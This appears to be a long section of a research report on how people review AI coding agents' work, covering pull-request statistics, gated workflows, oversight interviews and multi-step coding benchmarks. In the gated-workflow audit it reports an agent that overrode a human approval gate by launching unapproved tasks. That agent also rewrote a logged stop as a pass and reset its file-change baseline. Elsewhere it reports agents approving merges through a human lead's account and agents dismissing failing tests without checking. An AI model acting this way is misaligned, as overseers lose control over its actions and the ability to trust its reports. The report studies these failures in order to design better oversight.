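The largest dataset from public repositories, AIDev, contains 930,292 pull requests written by agents in 116,211 repositories, according to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026). *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) notes that AIDev does not separate agents working alone from agents directed by a developer. Its figures therefore mix closely supervised work with work that had almost no supervision.

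Agents submit larger changes than people do. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compares 18,375 pull requests written with agents and 95,759 written by people in 391 Java repositories. The median pull request was 93 lines with agents and 52 without. The median time to merge was 0.6 hours with agents and 9.7 hours without. Many of the agent pull requests were merged too quickly to have had a careful independent review. The repositories had a median of three contributors, so contributors may often have merged their own work.

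Reviewers in popular projects are stricter. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), maintainers of projects with at least 500 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes) had merged 6,774 of 11,048 closed agent pull requests, or 61%. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) gives similar rates for pull requests that someone other than the author had reviewed or commented on, with 61.6% for the agent Devin and 68.0% for GitHub Copilot. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes an analysis in which larger changes were less likely to be merged and caused more friction in review for every agent covered. These merge rates include only changes that somebody decided on, and they show what reviewers accepted, which may differ from what was sound.

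Results on reviewers' effort conflict. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. At the company that set the doubling target, AI-written changes needed no more rounds than similar-sized changes by the same author, but took about 20% longer between the first human review and merging. Models in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) predicted acceptance well from what was known when a pull request opened, but explained little of the variation in comments and time to merge. A company could therefore find it easier to predict which agent deliverables will pass review than to budget the hours for reviewing them.

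Many changes get no review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most AI-assisted pull requests closed without an explicit review, and that contributors with little ownership of the code got theirs approved faster than core members did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracks the open repositories of 224 organizations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. Weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap, which suggests that a few prolific people cause it. The review rate for developers who operate fleets of agents fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

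### Whether splitting lowers the total

Splitting a job makes each review shorter but leaves the same number of lines to read. Fagan's teams read 150 lines an hour. Suppose the reviewer of the bicycle company's tool reads at that rate, the tool is 2,400 lines long, and each review takes 10 minutes to start.

| Size of each change | Reviews | Starting time | Reading time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
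| 480 lines | 5 | 0.8 hours | 16 hours | 16.8 hours |
| 100 lines | 24 | 4 hours | 16 hours | 20 hours |
| 24 lines | 100 | 16.7 hours | 16 hours | 32.7 hours |

Reviewing the work in changes of Google's typical size would take nearly twice as long as five large reviews. Even the five large reviews would take more than three times the five hours assumed for the daily gates, because at those gates the reviewer examines a deliverable without reading every line.

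The field data do not show that small changes recover any of that time, although they could if they prevented enough rework or if reviewers read them faster. Kudrjavets and colleagues conclude that splitting may make a change easier to review or more likely to be accepted, but does not reduce the overall time to review or merge it. If ten small changes depend on one another, the author may have to wait for review ten times. The better argument for splitting is that a reviewer who reads 100 lines at a sitting is less likely to skim the last file.

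In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, but the results do not support the idea that this eliminates the difficulty of reviewing so much code. The interviews suggest that developers turn to AI review because the volume of code has already grown.

### Who reviews the design

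Fagan's method included an inspection of the design before anyone wrote code. When a piece of code had many connections to others, he suggested inviting the programmers of neighboring parts to the inspection. He also listed inspections of those connections as a separate use of the method. In one of his examples, 31% of the errors in the most error-prone modules involved connections, compared with a usual 18%.

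Review of small changes has no built-in step for reviewing the design. Some Google developers interviewed by Sadowski and colleagues wanted the design mostly settled before the first review, while others expected to discuss it during review, which caused friction. A reviewer who receives 24 lines can judge whether they are clear and correct, but by then the author has usually chosen the structure they fit into.

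Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which 75% of the defects found in review made the code harder to change later but did not affect how it worked at the time. Review is useful here because tests rarely catch such defects, though they can be as local as a confusing name. Review can also improve the code's structure. According to *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), senior reviewers prompted nearly 45% of the confirmed refactorings (reorganizations of code that leave its behavior unchanged) in one study. Such improvements depend on having a reviewer who knows how the whole system fits together.

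Faults that span several parts are harder to see. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compares reviews that caught security defects with reviews that missed them in Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. The number of directories a change touched was the strongest predictor of whether reviewers missed a defect, and they missed more as it rose. Splitting such a change by directory would make each review look easier, but no single review would then cover a fault in how the directories work together. In the bicycle tool, the line that writes a zero and the line that averages the column could arrive in separate pull requests days apart, each with passing tests.

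The same study found that reviewers were more likely to catch a defect if they had reviewed that file before, whereas general reviewing experience did not help. This is a reason to have one person review an agent's related pull requests, rather than assigning each one to whoever is free.

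## Logs and interviews from agents working under gates

A pull request is a gate on one finished change, so its record begins only when somebody submits the code. Few records cover agents that worked under gates from the first decision. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) audited nine such jobs from seven of their own projects, which ran in September and October. The jobs included a numerical solver, a test of a trading strategy on past data, revisions of two technical books, and the paper that reports the audit.

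### Six stages and a reviewer with a checklist

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did the work in six stages. The user starts each stage, and each of the first four produces a document that the user must approve in words before the next stage can begin. A second AI agent, which can read files but not change them, checks each document against a fixed list of defects for that stage and grades each finding as blocking, serious or an observation. The main agent fixes the blocking ones and passes the rest to the user.

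The reviewer's reports survive for four of the seven projects.

| Stage | What it produces | First reviews with a blocking finding | Blocking findings in all reviews | Reviewer tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision record | One decision, the rejected alternatives and what would reopen it | 3 of 4 | 8 | 0.19 |
| Specification | Requirements, with a source for each technical claim | 4 of 4 | 35 | 2.17 |
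| Plan | Files to change, side effects, and steps with a check for each | 3 of 4 | 11 | 4.69 |
| Task list | Small tasks, each naming the files it may change | 4 of 4 | 18 | 4.09 |
| Execution | The work itself and a log | 1 of 3 | 3 | 0.56 |
| Archive | Stored records and proposed lessons for later jobs | 0 of 1 | 0 | 0.03 |

The reviewer reported a blocking defect in its first review of 15 of the 20 documents, and 72 of its 75 blocking findings came before execution. That fits GitLab's advice to put the main review on the plan, but most of the reviewing also happened before execution. Of the 111 reviews, 104 covered the first four documents, and during execution the reviewer read the log, not the finished work. Abdo and Brom did not check whether the findings were real defects. The reviewer reported at least one defect in all but five reviews, although its instructions describe reporting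 none as the normal result.

The most common blocking defects were technical claims without evidence, acceptance criteria that depended on opinion, and tests that nobody could run as written. A checklist finds these well because a reviewer can see them in the document itself or by comparing it with the previous one. But if the bicycle company's decision record misread "demand", the specification, plan and task list could all agree with it and still pass.

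The reviews used at least 11.7 million tokens. A blocking finding in a plan took about seven times as many tokens as one in a specification. In the three projects with surviving transcripts, repeat reviews that the workflow did not call for used 75% of the reviewer's tokens. Thirty of these repeats followed a report with no blocking findings, and six of the thirty reported a blocking defect in the revised document.

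Abdo and Brom did not record human hours, the most important measure here. The user approved four documents whether the task list had 20 tasks or 202, so review time could grow more slowly than the number of tasks. But a longer task list takes longer to read, and the 111 reports also contained 433 lesser findings for the user to consider, some of them probably repeats.

Across the nine jobs, agents completed 288 of 581 planned tasks. They completed 225 of 227 in the seven smaller jobs, but 63 of 354 in the two largest, both book revisions. One book revision was still in progress when the study ended and the other had stopped partway, so it is impossible to tell from these figures whether size or gates held them back.

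### What the file checks caught

During execution, the main agent hands each task to a fresh agent that sees only that task and the files it may change. After each block of tasks, the main agent lists every file in the project folder with its size and modification time and compares the list with one from the start of the session. If a file that was not declared in any task has changed, the work should stop.

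The main agent flagged 11 of 247 such checks. Six flags came from file-synchronization software that had touched the folder, three from changes the main agent made mid-session, apparently at the authors' request, and one from a test command that rebuilt some files. Only one came from an agent exceeding its task, by running a syntax check that left temporary files behind. The checks stopped the work four times, three of them because of the synchronization software.

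A clean check is also weak evidence of quality, because it covers which files changed but not their contents. The bicycle company's loader would pass while writing its zeros into the table it had permission to write to.

The main agent often decided for itself whether a rule applied, and it usually continued. In one case it logged a stop, then seconds later ran a script to change that entry to a pass. It edited the wrong row instead and carried on. On at least three occasions it created a new starting list that included changes made outside any task.

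It also overrode a human gate. While revising one of the books, it asked the authors whether to keep a chapter's figures or replace them, took an ambiguous reply as consent, and added four tasks to the approved list. The reviewer reported that nobody had approved them, but the main agent edited the tasks and launched them within two minutes. The authors later ordered it to undo the result.

The authors caused part of the trouble by asking for changes during sessions and editing a chapter while an agent was writing to it. The workflow had no procedure for approving changes once execution had begun. A company that expects reviewers to change their minds, as people in the browser experiments did, would need one.

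### Gates in the prompt and gates in code

Almost every control in this workflow was an instruction to the model it was meant to restrain. Abdo and Brom borrow a distinction from Consort, another framework for coding agents, between three ways of keeping an agent to the rules: telling it what to do, giving it a strong specification and plan and then trusting it to build, and running it inside controls it cannot edit. The reviewer's read-only access was the third kind, because Claude Code itself withheld the tools for changing files. The approvals and file checks depended on the main agent following instructions.

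Agents respond to instructions but don't always follow them. In a pilot of 76 paired scenarios that Abdo and Brom cite, Claude Code never went beyond the request when the prompt stated what was out of scope, but did so in 17.1% of runs when it didn't. They also cite a study of scientific software in which agents worked in repeated loops. When only the prompt set a limit, the loops ran past it, and one reached 67 rounds against a limit of 30. When the surrounding software enforced the limit, the agents completed about as many files as a more elaborate multi-agent workflow, at about a third of the cost per file.

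Enforcing a gate in code would mean that the software does not launch the next stage until a person approves, and that the agent cannot record that approval or edit the log. Abdo and Brom suggest such controls but did not test them.

Even an enforced gate can fail if the agent can act as the human reviewer. At the fintech startup, agents used the technical lead's account to approve 71 merges, over a quarter of those made after the startup's software began requiring approval from someone other than the author.

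The audit cannot show what any of these controls prevented. There was no comparison group, so the agents might have kept to their files without the checks. Abdo and Brom also designed the workflow and were its only users, and Claude Code both wrote and analyzed the logs.

### How much people read before approving

Software can stop an agent from continuing until someone approves its work, but it cannot make that person check the work. For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026), Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners who write specifications for coding agents. Eight had built tools for writing specifications. Most of the other 13 read specifications only in part or had other agents review them, for example by asking a different model to look for gaps. Length probably doesn't fully explain this, since a typical specification in the public projects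 the researchers examined has about 670 words and takes a few minutes to read.

The people who did read specifications in full typically worked where review was a team activity involving product managers, senior engineers and technical leads. This is the more encouraging result for milestone reviews, because a company can decide who attends a gate. But it comes from only a few interviews, and teams that review together may differ in other ways.

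The researchers also examined 266 active public repositories. A single author wrote 98.3% of the specification files with a recorded history, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments attached to specific lines. These figures do not show how closely anyone read the files, since colleagues may discuss a specification in a meeting or chat.

Practitioners also skipped the whole process when it seemed too slow. Most used it for large new features but not for small tasks, bug fixes or urgent repairs. Urgent repairs to a running system are risky, so time pressure can lead practitioners to skip a gate where AWS's guidance would call for one.

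Most interviewees said that specifications made agents more reliable, and some said they could delegate longer tasks with less supervision. They also reported more planning and review work, and could not tell how much of the benefit came from specifications rather than better models. After months of use, one team on Reddit concluded, "We couldn't prove it improved the code."

A less expected benefit was that some people learned from reading the agent's draft how it had understood them and what they had not yet decided. An early gate can therefore help reviewers decide what they want as well as check the agent's understanding of the request, provided they read the draft themselves instead of passing it to another model.

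### How developers supervise day to day

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, the researchers' employer. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, occasionally watched it run, and reviewed the result. Most never deliberately followed the agent's reasoning as it worked. They had split the job into pieces small enough to check afterward, so there was little to watch.

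One developer learned not to leave an agent alone with a large job. The agent would settle a technical question in one part of the project, forget the decision hours later, and settle it differently in another part, so the parts did not fit together. After cleaning up these integration errors, the developer split jobs into small pieces and defined what each piece receives and returns.

Corrections took more work than the cost formula assumes. After an agent fixed one problem, developers felt they had to reread all the code because the agent might have changed something else. If each error makes the reviewer reread the whole interval at the assumed three minutes per hour of agent work, the best review interval falls from 14 hours to 12. A 40-hour task then takes 3.3 reviewer-hours instead of 2.8, not counting the first reading. The increase is modest, but it assumes that one round of correction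 is enough.

Redirecting an agent partway through did not always work either. One developer found that a corrected agent failed to get back on track, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Starting over at a gate would waste a lot of a human worker's time, but when an agent can redo the work overnight, it may take less effort than continuing to correct it.

Mitchell and colleagues describe developers trusting plans and passing tests as shortcuts. Developers also skimmed summaries and lists of functions for anything odd, and they trusted the agent more where they knew less. One shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding it "looked legit". Another felt safer when two agents gave similar answers, although two models can make the same mistake. At the bicycle company, a manager who knows the stations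 but not statistics would also be reviewing unfamiliar work at the third gate.

Developers also reviewed agents' work more closely when the stakes were higher, without a written policy for doing so. One read and approved every line of software that colleagues depended on, while another let agents run freely on prototypes.

The interviews come from well-resourced companies and from a time when people gave agents fairly small tasks. Reviewing everything afterward was practical partly because there was little to review. Dhanorkar and colleagues say that longer and more complex tasks need separate study.

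### How often people step in

Most agents that companies had deployed by 2025 ran too briefly to need a milestone review. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed the developers of 86 systems in production or pilot use and conducted 20 case studies. They found that 68% of the systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work. Teams deliberately limited how long their agents ran, giving up some capability to keep control.

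Stopping an agent after every ten actions does not work for longer tasks. If the bicycle company's agent did so during its 2,000 actions, someone would have to respond 200 times. The survey recruited respondents through the researchers' networks and events for people who build agents, and respondents could skip questions. Its data end in November 2025, before agents could attempt week-long tasks.

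OpenAI reports that in the six months to September 2026, over half of its researchers' successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier produced this figure, using only tasks whose outcome it could establish. A one-word reply counts the same as an hour of debugging, and some of the tasks might have succeeded without help. The figure also excludes failed tasks, some of which may have taken more human time than the successful ones.

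Somewhat under half of the successful tasks needed no one to step in, but nobody could have known in advance which ones.

One answer is to let the agent's own confidence decide what a person sees. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this with 16 agent systems on 750 medical audits. In each audit the agent reads a patient's record, answers a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury after a scan, and states how confident it is. The software accepts answers above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a clinician. If *c* is the share it accepts, *a* the success rate among those, and *h* the clinician's success rate on the others, overall reliability is

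*R* = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*

The researchers then choose the threshold that reaches a target reliability with the least review, using one set of cases. They confirm it on another set, where a cautious lower estimate of *R*, not just the average, must meet the target.

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, answering 72.8% and 72.5% of the audits correctly. To reach 76% reliability, however, a clinician had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 audits. Which agent needs less review therefore depends on how well each one's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, which accuracy does not measure.

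This method can assume a value for the reviewer's success rate, *h*. Chatrath and colleagues can calculate the lowest value at which an agent still qualifies, so a hospital would know what rate its clinicians must achieve. People in the experiments caught only about half of wrong answers, so a hospital should measure its clinicians' rate before relying on the result. The audits are also separate short cases that a person reviews once, at the end. In a longer task, an agent could be confident about how it handled missing trip records and never trigger a review.

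### Errors that nobody recorded

Chatrath and colleagues could test many thresholds on the same saved runs because each decision came after the agent had finished and could not change what it did. A gate in the middle of a run does change what the agent does, and they note that testing a policy with such gates means running the agent again under it or simulating the run. Old logs therefore cannot show how a task would have gone with twice as many gates, or with none.

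Logs record what people and agents did, and interviews add their reasons, but neither can list the errors that everybody missed. In Abdo and Brom's projects, the file check covered a single folder, so changes elsewhere are recorded only where an agent happened to report them. The main agent also saved its file lists only for whole sessions, and nobody can now repeat the 247 checks.

Someone still has to act on a warning once it is in the log. Agents in one book project noted four times in a single session that the text never referred to two of the figures. The main agent copied each note into its list of findings, but no one acted on them until the authors read the chapter. The nine logs contain 430 notes of this kind.

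*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to read the complete records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The error typically entered less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged that something was wrong in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the mistake. The agents usually changed their next step but kept the false belief that caused the problem.

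This supports early gates, and it suggests that a reviewer who finds an error should have the wrong assumption removed from the plan, not just ask for another attempt. But these were mostly short question-answering and programming tasks with nobody supervising. The model that read the records also had the information that every run had failed, which a reviewer at a gate does not have. In 59% of the runs with a human label for where the error began, the model's answer was within one step of that label.

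A company can estimate how many faults its reviewers miss by having two of them review the same deliverable separately. Suppose the first finds ten faults and the second finds eight, with four in common. The second reviewer caught four of the first one's ten, so the second reviewer's eight are probably about 40% of all the faults, which would make the total 20. Together they found 14, which leaves about six unfound. The repeat reviews in Abdo and Brom's projects can't be used this way, because the agent revised the documents between reviews. The estimate is too low if some faults are hard for everyone to see, as the zeros in the trip table might be.

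## Repeated-change benchmarks and repository studies of hidden technical debt

Comparing two reviewers' findings can help estimate how many faults a deliverable contains, but it cannot reveal technical debt, which is not yet a fault. Code has technical debt when it does everything the company asked for but is hard to change because its author took a shortcut that matters only when the next request arrives. Milestone reviews are poorly suited to catching this because reviewers mainly check whether the work is correct, and code with technical debt often passes that check.

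### Four accepted changes and a fifth that fails

As an illustration, suppose the bicycle company has a small program that reads trip records, and the company asks its agent for five changes in a row. A trip of under two minutes usually means that someone found a flat tire and put the bicycle back, so the program should ignore it. The company tests each change on one day's 500 records, which include 20 trips of under two minutes and 15 of between two and three minutes.

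| Request | What the agent adds | How the new code applies the rule | Trips counted on the test day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Count the day's trips | A counting function | Keeps trips of 2 minutes or more | 480 |
| 2. Draw a weekly chart | A second function that reads the records itself | Keeps trips of 2 minutes or more | 480 |
| 3. Export trips for the city council | A third function | Drops trips under 120 seconds | 480 |
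| 4. Warn staff about unusually busy days | A fourth function | Drops trips under 2 minutes | 480 |

Every test passes, and a reviewer who reads only the new lines sees a correct rule each time. For the fifth change, the company raises the limit to three minutes. The agent finds the three copies of the rule that use minutes, changes them and updates their tests. The count, the chart and the warnings now use 465 trips, but the council's export still contains 480. The export's tests still pass because the agent did not change them. Only a test that compares the export with the count would fail.

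The first four changes contained no errors for reviewers to catch. The weakness was that the same rule appeared in four places in the program. If the agent has a 95% chance of finding each copy, it finds all four 81% of the time. With ten copies, it would find them all only 60% of the time. If the agent had put the rule in one shared function, the fifth change would have altered a single line.

The outage error was different because the loader's zeros were already wrong when the loader reached its gate. Better checks at that gate would catch them, but only better-organized code would prevent the missed copy.

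### Agents that build on their own work

Most coding benchmarks give an agent one task on human-written code and grade the result once. In several benchmarks from 2026, each step starts from the code the agent left after the previous step.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems that grow over three to eight stages. In one, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files for text. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that hard-codes Python into its search logic has to rewrite much of it later. The specifications describe only what the program must do, so the agent chooses the design, and at each new stage it has only the existing code and the new request. None of the 15 models passed every stage of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests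 at 14.8% of stages, or 28.1% excluding tests carried over from earlier stages.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 98 milestones, which are groups of related changes from the histories of seven open-source projects. The models kept adding features at a steady rate, but faults accumulated faster than the models could fix them, and progress eventually stalled. Two similarly named benchmarks test something narrower. According to Deng and colleagues, SWE-EVO bundles everything between two software releases into one task, and SWE-CI follows successive changes but lets the agents see the reference tests.

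The most recent benchmarks used stronger models. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed how developers had extended 73 features, each in 2 to 10 stages, across 53 projects. Ten agents repeated the work, each in one continuous session and without test results. *Built on Broken Assumptions* (BOBA; Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) ran ten models through 280 chains of 20 requests, taken from 140 Python projects, and started a new conversation for every request.

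| Benchmark | Success on a single step | Success on the whole |
|---|---|---|
| SlopCodeBench | 28% of stages, judged on their own tests (best model) | No problem with every stage passing |
| SWE-Milestone | Score above 80% on separate milestones | Score of 38% at best |
| FeatureArc | 62.7% of first stages | 28.5% of finished features |
| BOBA-Bench | 95% of requests taken one at a time | 51% of chains |

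Part of the drop comes from small failure rates compounding, as with the stages that are each right 99% of the time. In BOBA-Bench, a request fails 3% to 6% of the time. At a 5% failure rate, an agent would complete 20 requests without a failure 36% of the time. The ten models did so in 39% of attempts. The 51% in the table is higher because it also includes chains that had failures along the way but passed every test at the end.

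FeatureArc gives the closest parallel to a gate. The last stage passed its own tests in 273 runs, but in 69 of them the finished feature failed when tested as a whole. A reviewer who judged only the latest deliverable would have accepted a faulty feature about one time in four. Accurate checks at every stage would have done much better. When every stage had passed the tests of its own new behavior, only 7.3% of finished features failed the combined tests of all the new behavior. Few long features are in that group, however, because the agents completed 44.4% of two-stage features and 1.5% of those with five or more stages.

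### Unnoticed mistakes or tangled code

To find out why later steps fail, Cuadron and Gupta gave models the same later requests with different starting code. When the models' earlier code had passed hidden tests, they did only one percentage point worse on average with it than with the developers' code. When the code contained a mistake that nobody had reported, the next request failed 18 points more often on average, partly because requests that follow a mistake tend to be harder. The same requests still failed 9 to 19 points less often when the model started from the developers' code.

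Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with five coding systems and two models in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They built 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks and ran each later task twice, once on the developers' earlier changes and once on the agent's own. Agents' success rate was 5.6 points lower on their own code, and 14 points lower if all earlier tests also had to pass. Two thirds of the agent-written starting points already failed an earlier test. When the starting point passed all earlier tests and the agent had not already solved the next task by accident, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, a difference compatible with zero.

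Both results suggest that agents leave behind mistakes more often than tangled code. Earlier evidence suggested the opposite. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed working functions from existing projects and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only rewrites that passed the project's existing tests, then gave the agent a further task. In most comparisons, agents did worse on agent-written code than on the original, by up to 13.1 points. In 454 cases, the agent succeeded with one version of the earlier code but not the other, and in 64% of these it succeeded with the human version.

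Standard measures of tangled code did not explain those losses. Changes in how the code checked its input and handled errors predicted them most clearly. These are often faults that the tests did not cover, like the loader's zeros, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Patel and colleagues also tested older models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. But the newer evidence can't rule out slow-building debt, because the developers' changes in the maintenance sequences had a median of 17 lines, and three tasks are too few for much duplication to accumulate.

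### What happens to the structure of the code

Orlanski and colleagues measured structure separately from correctness. Their measure of erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with more than ten independent paths. They calculate each function's complexity by multiplying its number of paths by the square root of its length in lines. For example, a 100-line function with 16 paths has a complexity of 160. Four 25-line functions with 4 paths each have a combined complexity of 80, so a program made of all five has an erosion of 67%.

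Erosion averaged 68% across the agents' programs, compared with 34% in 473 open-source Python projects. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns, averaged 44% for the agents and 19% for the open-source projects. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with at least ten paths grew from 3.6 to 23.7.

In one program, for example, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines at the first stage to 240 by the eighth. The agent had given each of seven command options its own nearly identical pair of branches instead of writing one helper function. Each addition worked, as did the four copies of the bicycle company's rule.

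The comparison with human projects exaggerates the difference in one respect. The agents wrote new programs under a prompt that asked them only to solve the problem, while most of the human projects had users and maintainers, and many were years old. A benchmark stage also involves a different amount of work than a sampled change in a project's history, so the reported fivefold difference in how fast erosion grows is hard to interpret.

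### Projects that adopted an AI editor

Benchmark runs end within hours or days, but technical debt in real projects can take months to matter. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that began using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. The study identified these projects by a Cursor configuration file and matched them with 1,380 similar projects that had none. It compared the changes in each group over the same months so that a trend common to all projects would not count as an effect of Cursor.

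| Measure | Average change after adoption | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +29% | Gone after two months |
| Commits | +3%, compatible with zero | Rise in the first two months only |
| Warnings from automatic code analysis | +30% | Throughout the period studied |
| Code complexity | +42% | Throughout the period studied |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7%, compatible with zero | No clear effect |

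Most of the added complexity came with having more code. After adjusting for each project's growth, He and colleagues attributed a 9% increase in complexity to Cursor. They also estimated that complexity and warnings slow later work, but complexity would have had to increase about threefold to cancel the speed gained, and the actual increase was much smaller. Debt therefore explains at most part of the slowdown, and they suspect that many developers stopped using Cursor.

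These projects used models that are now well over a year old. The configuration file shows that someone tried Cursor, but not how much they used it. The effects on quality were stronger in projects where the people who edited that file also wrote most of the code, which makes a chance association less likely.

Evidence from 2026 is less direct. The extra bug fixes at the company that doubled its output may be a sign of debt, but they could also be repairs to new faults. Orlanski and colleagues compared 321 projects before and after January 2024, without knowing which ones used AI. They found that 59% had become more eroded, with a median increase of only 1.4 points.

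### How a mistake travels

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang and colleagues) examines 95 failed runs and finds that later steps also inherit earlier errors within a single task. In 42% of the runs, the original error was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a fact or a check it had never run. The error then passed through a median of five further steps before the failure. Typically an agent wrote a false belief into its plan and sent it to another agent, and one of them acted on it. Agents tended to carry a misread result further than an invented one, perhaps because the misread result was partly true.

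Some failures began outside the agents. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter blocked a request and ended the run. In 25 of those 26 runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A person who saw only the answer would have had no sign that this had happened.

The AI model that labeled the runs also judged which controls could have reached each error.

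| Control | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads evidence the agent ignored | 74% |
| A fixed description of the task and its limits | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the actual environment | 43% |
| Recording where each stored fact came from | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Tests | 21% |

Human review was never the most direct control, which is discouraging for milestone reviews. But nobody reran the tasks with these controls in place, and no person checked the model's judgments about them. The results are more useful for deciding what to do after finding an error. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the agent would have made the mistake again.

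### Which remedies have a measured effect

The best-tested remedy is an outside check between steps. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only "verification failed" and gave it one attempt at a repair. The share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. Restarting the agent without the message did not help. After a successful repair, the next request failed no more often than it did on code that had been right all along. The repairs also broke some things that had worked, and the share of chains where this happened rose by 3 to 9 points.

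Agents needed fewer rejections when the reviewer gave more detail. Two of the models repaired about 30% of mistakes after a single rejection with no explanation, and 54% to 59% after up to eight in a row. Naming the failing tests once achieved about as much as three unexplained rejections. A reviewer who sends work back should therefore describe what went wrong, even if they can't say why. Wrongly rejecting one sound change in ten did little harm, lowering chain completion by at most two points.

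The check in that experiment was a set of tests that always gave the correct verdict. People are less reliable, as the laboratory experiments showed, so a human check would probably help less. Another AI model is a poor substitute when it sees only the finished code. When the ten models judged whether an implementation was correct, they were right 53% of the time. The lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the incorrect implementations, and the strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. An independent judge would need the record of the work, and even then how much it would catch is only an estimate.

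Pan and colleagues recommend rerunning every earlier test after each change, which takes less of the reviewer's time because software does the repeated work however long the task becomes. A person still has to make sure that the tests cover what earlier stages were supposed to deliver, since the agents' own tests are a weak guide. In FeatureArc, when an agent's last test run passed, the stage met its hidden tests for new behavior 52.7% of the time, only slightly above the overall rate of 50.4%. When the last run failed, the agent dismissed the failure as unrelated or already present in 321 of 367 stages, but it had confirmed this by running the same test on the earlier code in only 23 of those 321.

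Reviewing all the code at intervals has only indirect support. It would catch cases like the 69 features that passed their last stage but failed as a whole, but none of these researchers compared different intervals. FeatureArc suggests starting early. In 36% of runs the agent failed the first stage, in 21% it first failed at the second, and in 13% it failed later and never recovered. For the bicycle company's trip program, a reviewer who looked at all the code after the third request could have seen the same rule three times and asked the agent to merge the copies.

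The value of requesting a small restructuring like this is still unmeasured, because every step in these benchmarks asks for new or changed behavior. The nearest test is a prompt that told agents to avoid wasteful and overcomplicated code. With GPT-5.5, it lowered erosion from 49% to 21%, but the share of stages passing every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across the prompts that Orlanski and colleagues tried, the cost per stage rose by about 12%. Cleaner code did not help the agents over three to eight stages, though it may help over a longer history or when people have to maintain the result. An instruction at the start is not enough, because quality still declined from stage to stage with two of the three models tested.

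### Whether stronger models have narrowed the gap

Newer models do better on long chains. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, completed 39.2% of the BOBA-Bench chains, while Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, completed 66.7%. Opus 5.5 also broke less of what already worked. After a single "verification failed" message, it repaired 60% of newly failing tests, compared with 36% for Opus 4.8.

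In FeatureArc, Opus 5.5's success rate fell from 83.6% on first stages to 49.3% on whole features. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the weakest agent tested, also lost 34.3 points, falling from 52.1% to 17.8%. Opus 5.5 therefore kept 59% of its initial success rate, and DeepSeek V4 Pro kept 34%. But Opus 5.5 was no better at noticing its earlier mistakes, overlooking the error after a failed stage 95.2% of the time, compared with 94.9% for all ten agents together. Most of its advantage seems to come from making fewer mistakes.

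Progress on code structure differs between AI developers. In SlopCodeBench, average erosion fell from 73% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex to 49% with GPT-5.5, but rose from 70% with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 to 76% with Opus 4.7. Gains on tests may also overstate gains in usable work, as METR's lower holistic scores for agents suggest. A maintainer could reject the bicycle company's program after its fourth change because it repeats the rule, even though it would pass every benchmark test.

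## Surveys and project data on stage-gate reviews in product development

The reviewers described so far look for faults in the work. Companies that develop new products also review work in stages, but their reviewers mainly decide whether to keep funding a project. Many use stage-gate, a process that Robert Cooper, a management professor at McMaster University in Canada, named in the 1980s after studying how successful product teams worked. Researchers have since surveyed hundreds of companies about their reviews and followed a few projects closely.

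### Stages, gates and gatekeepers

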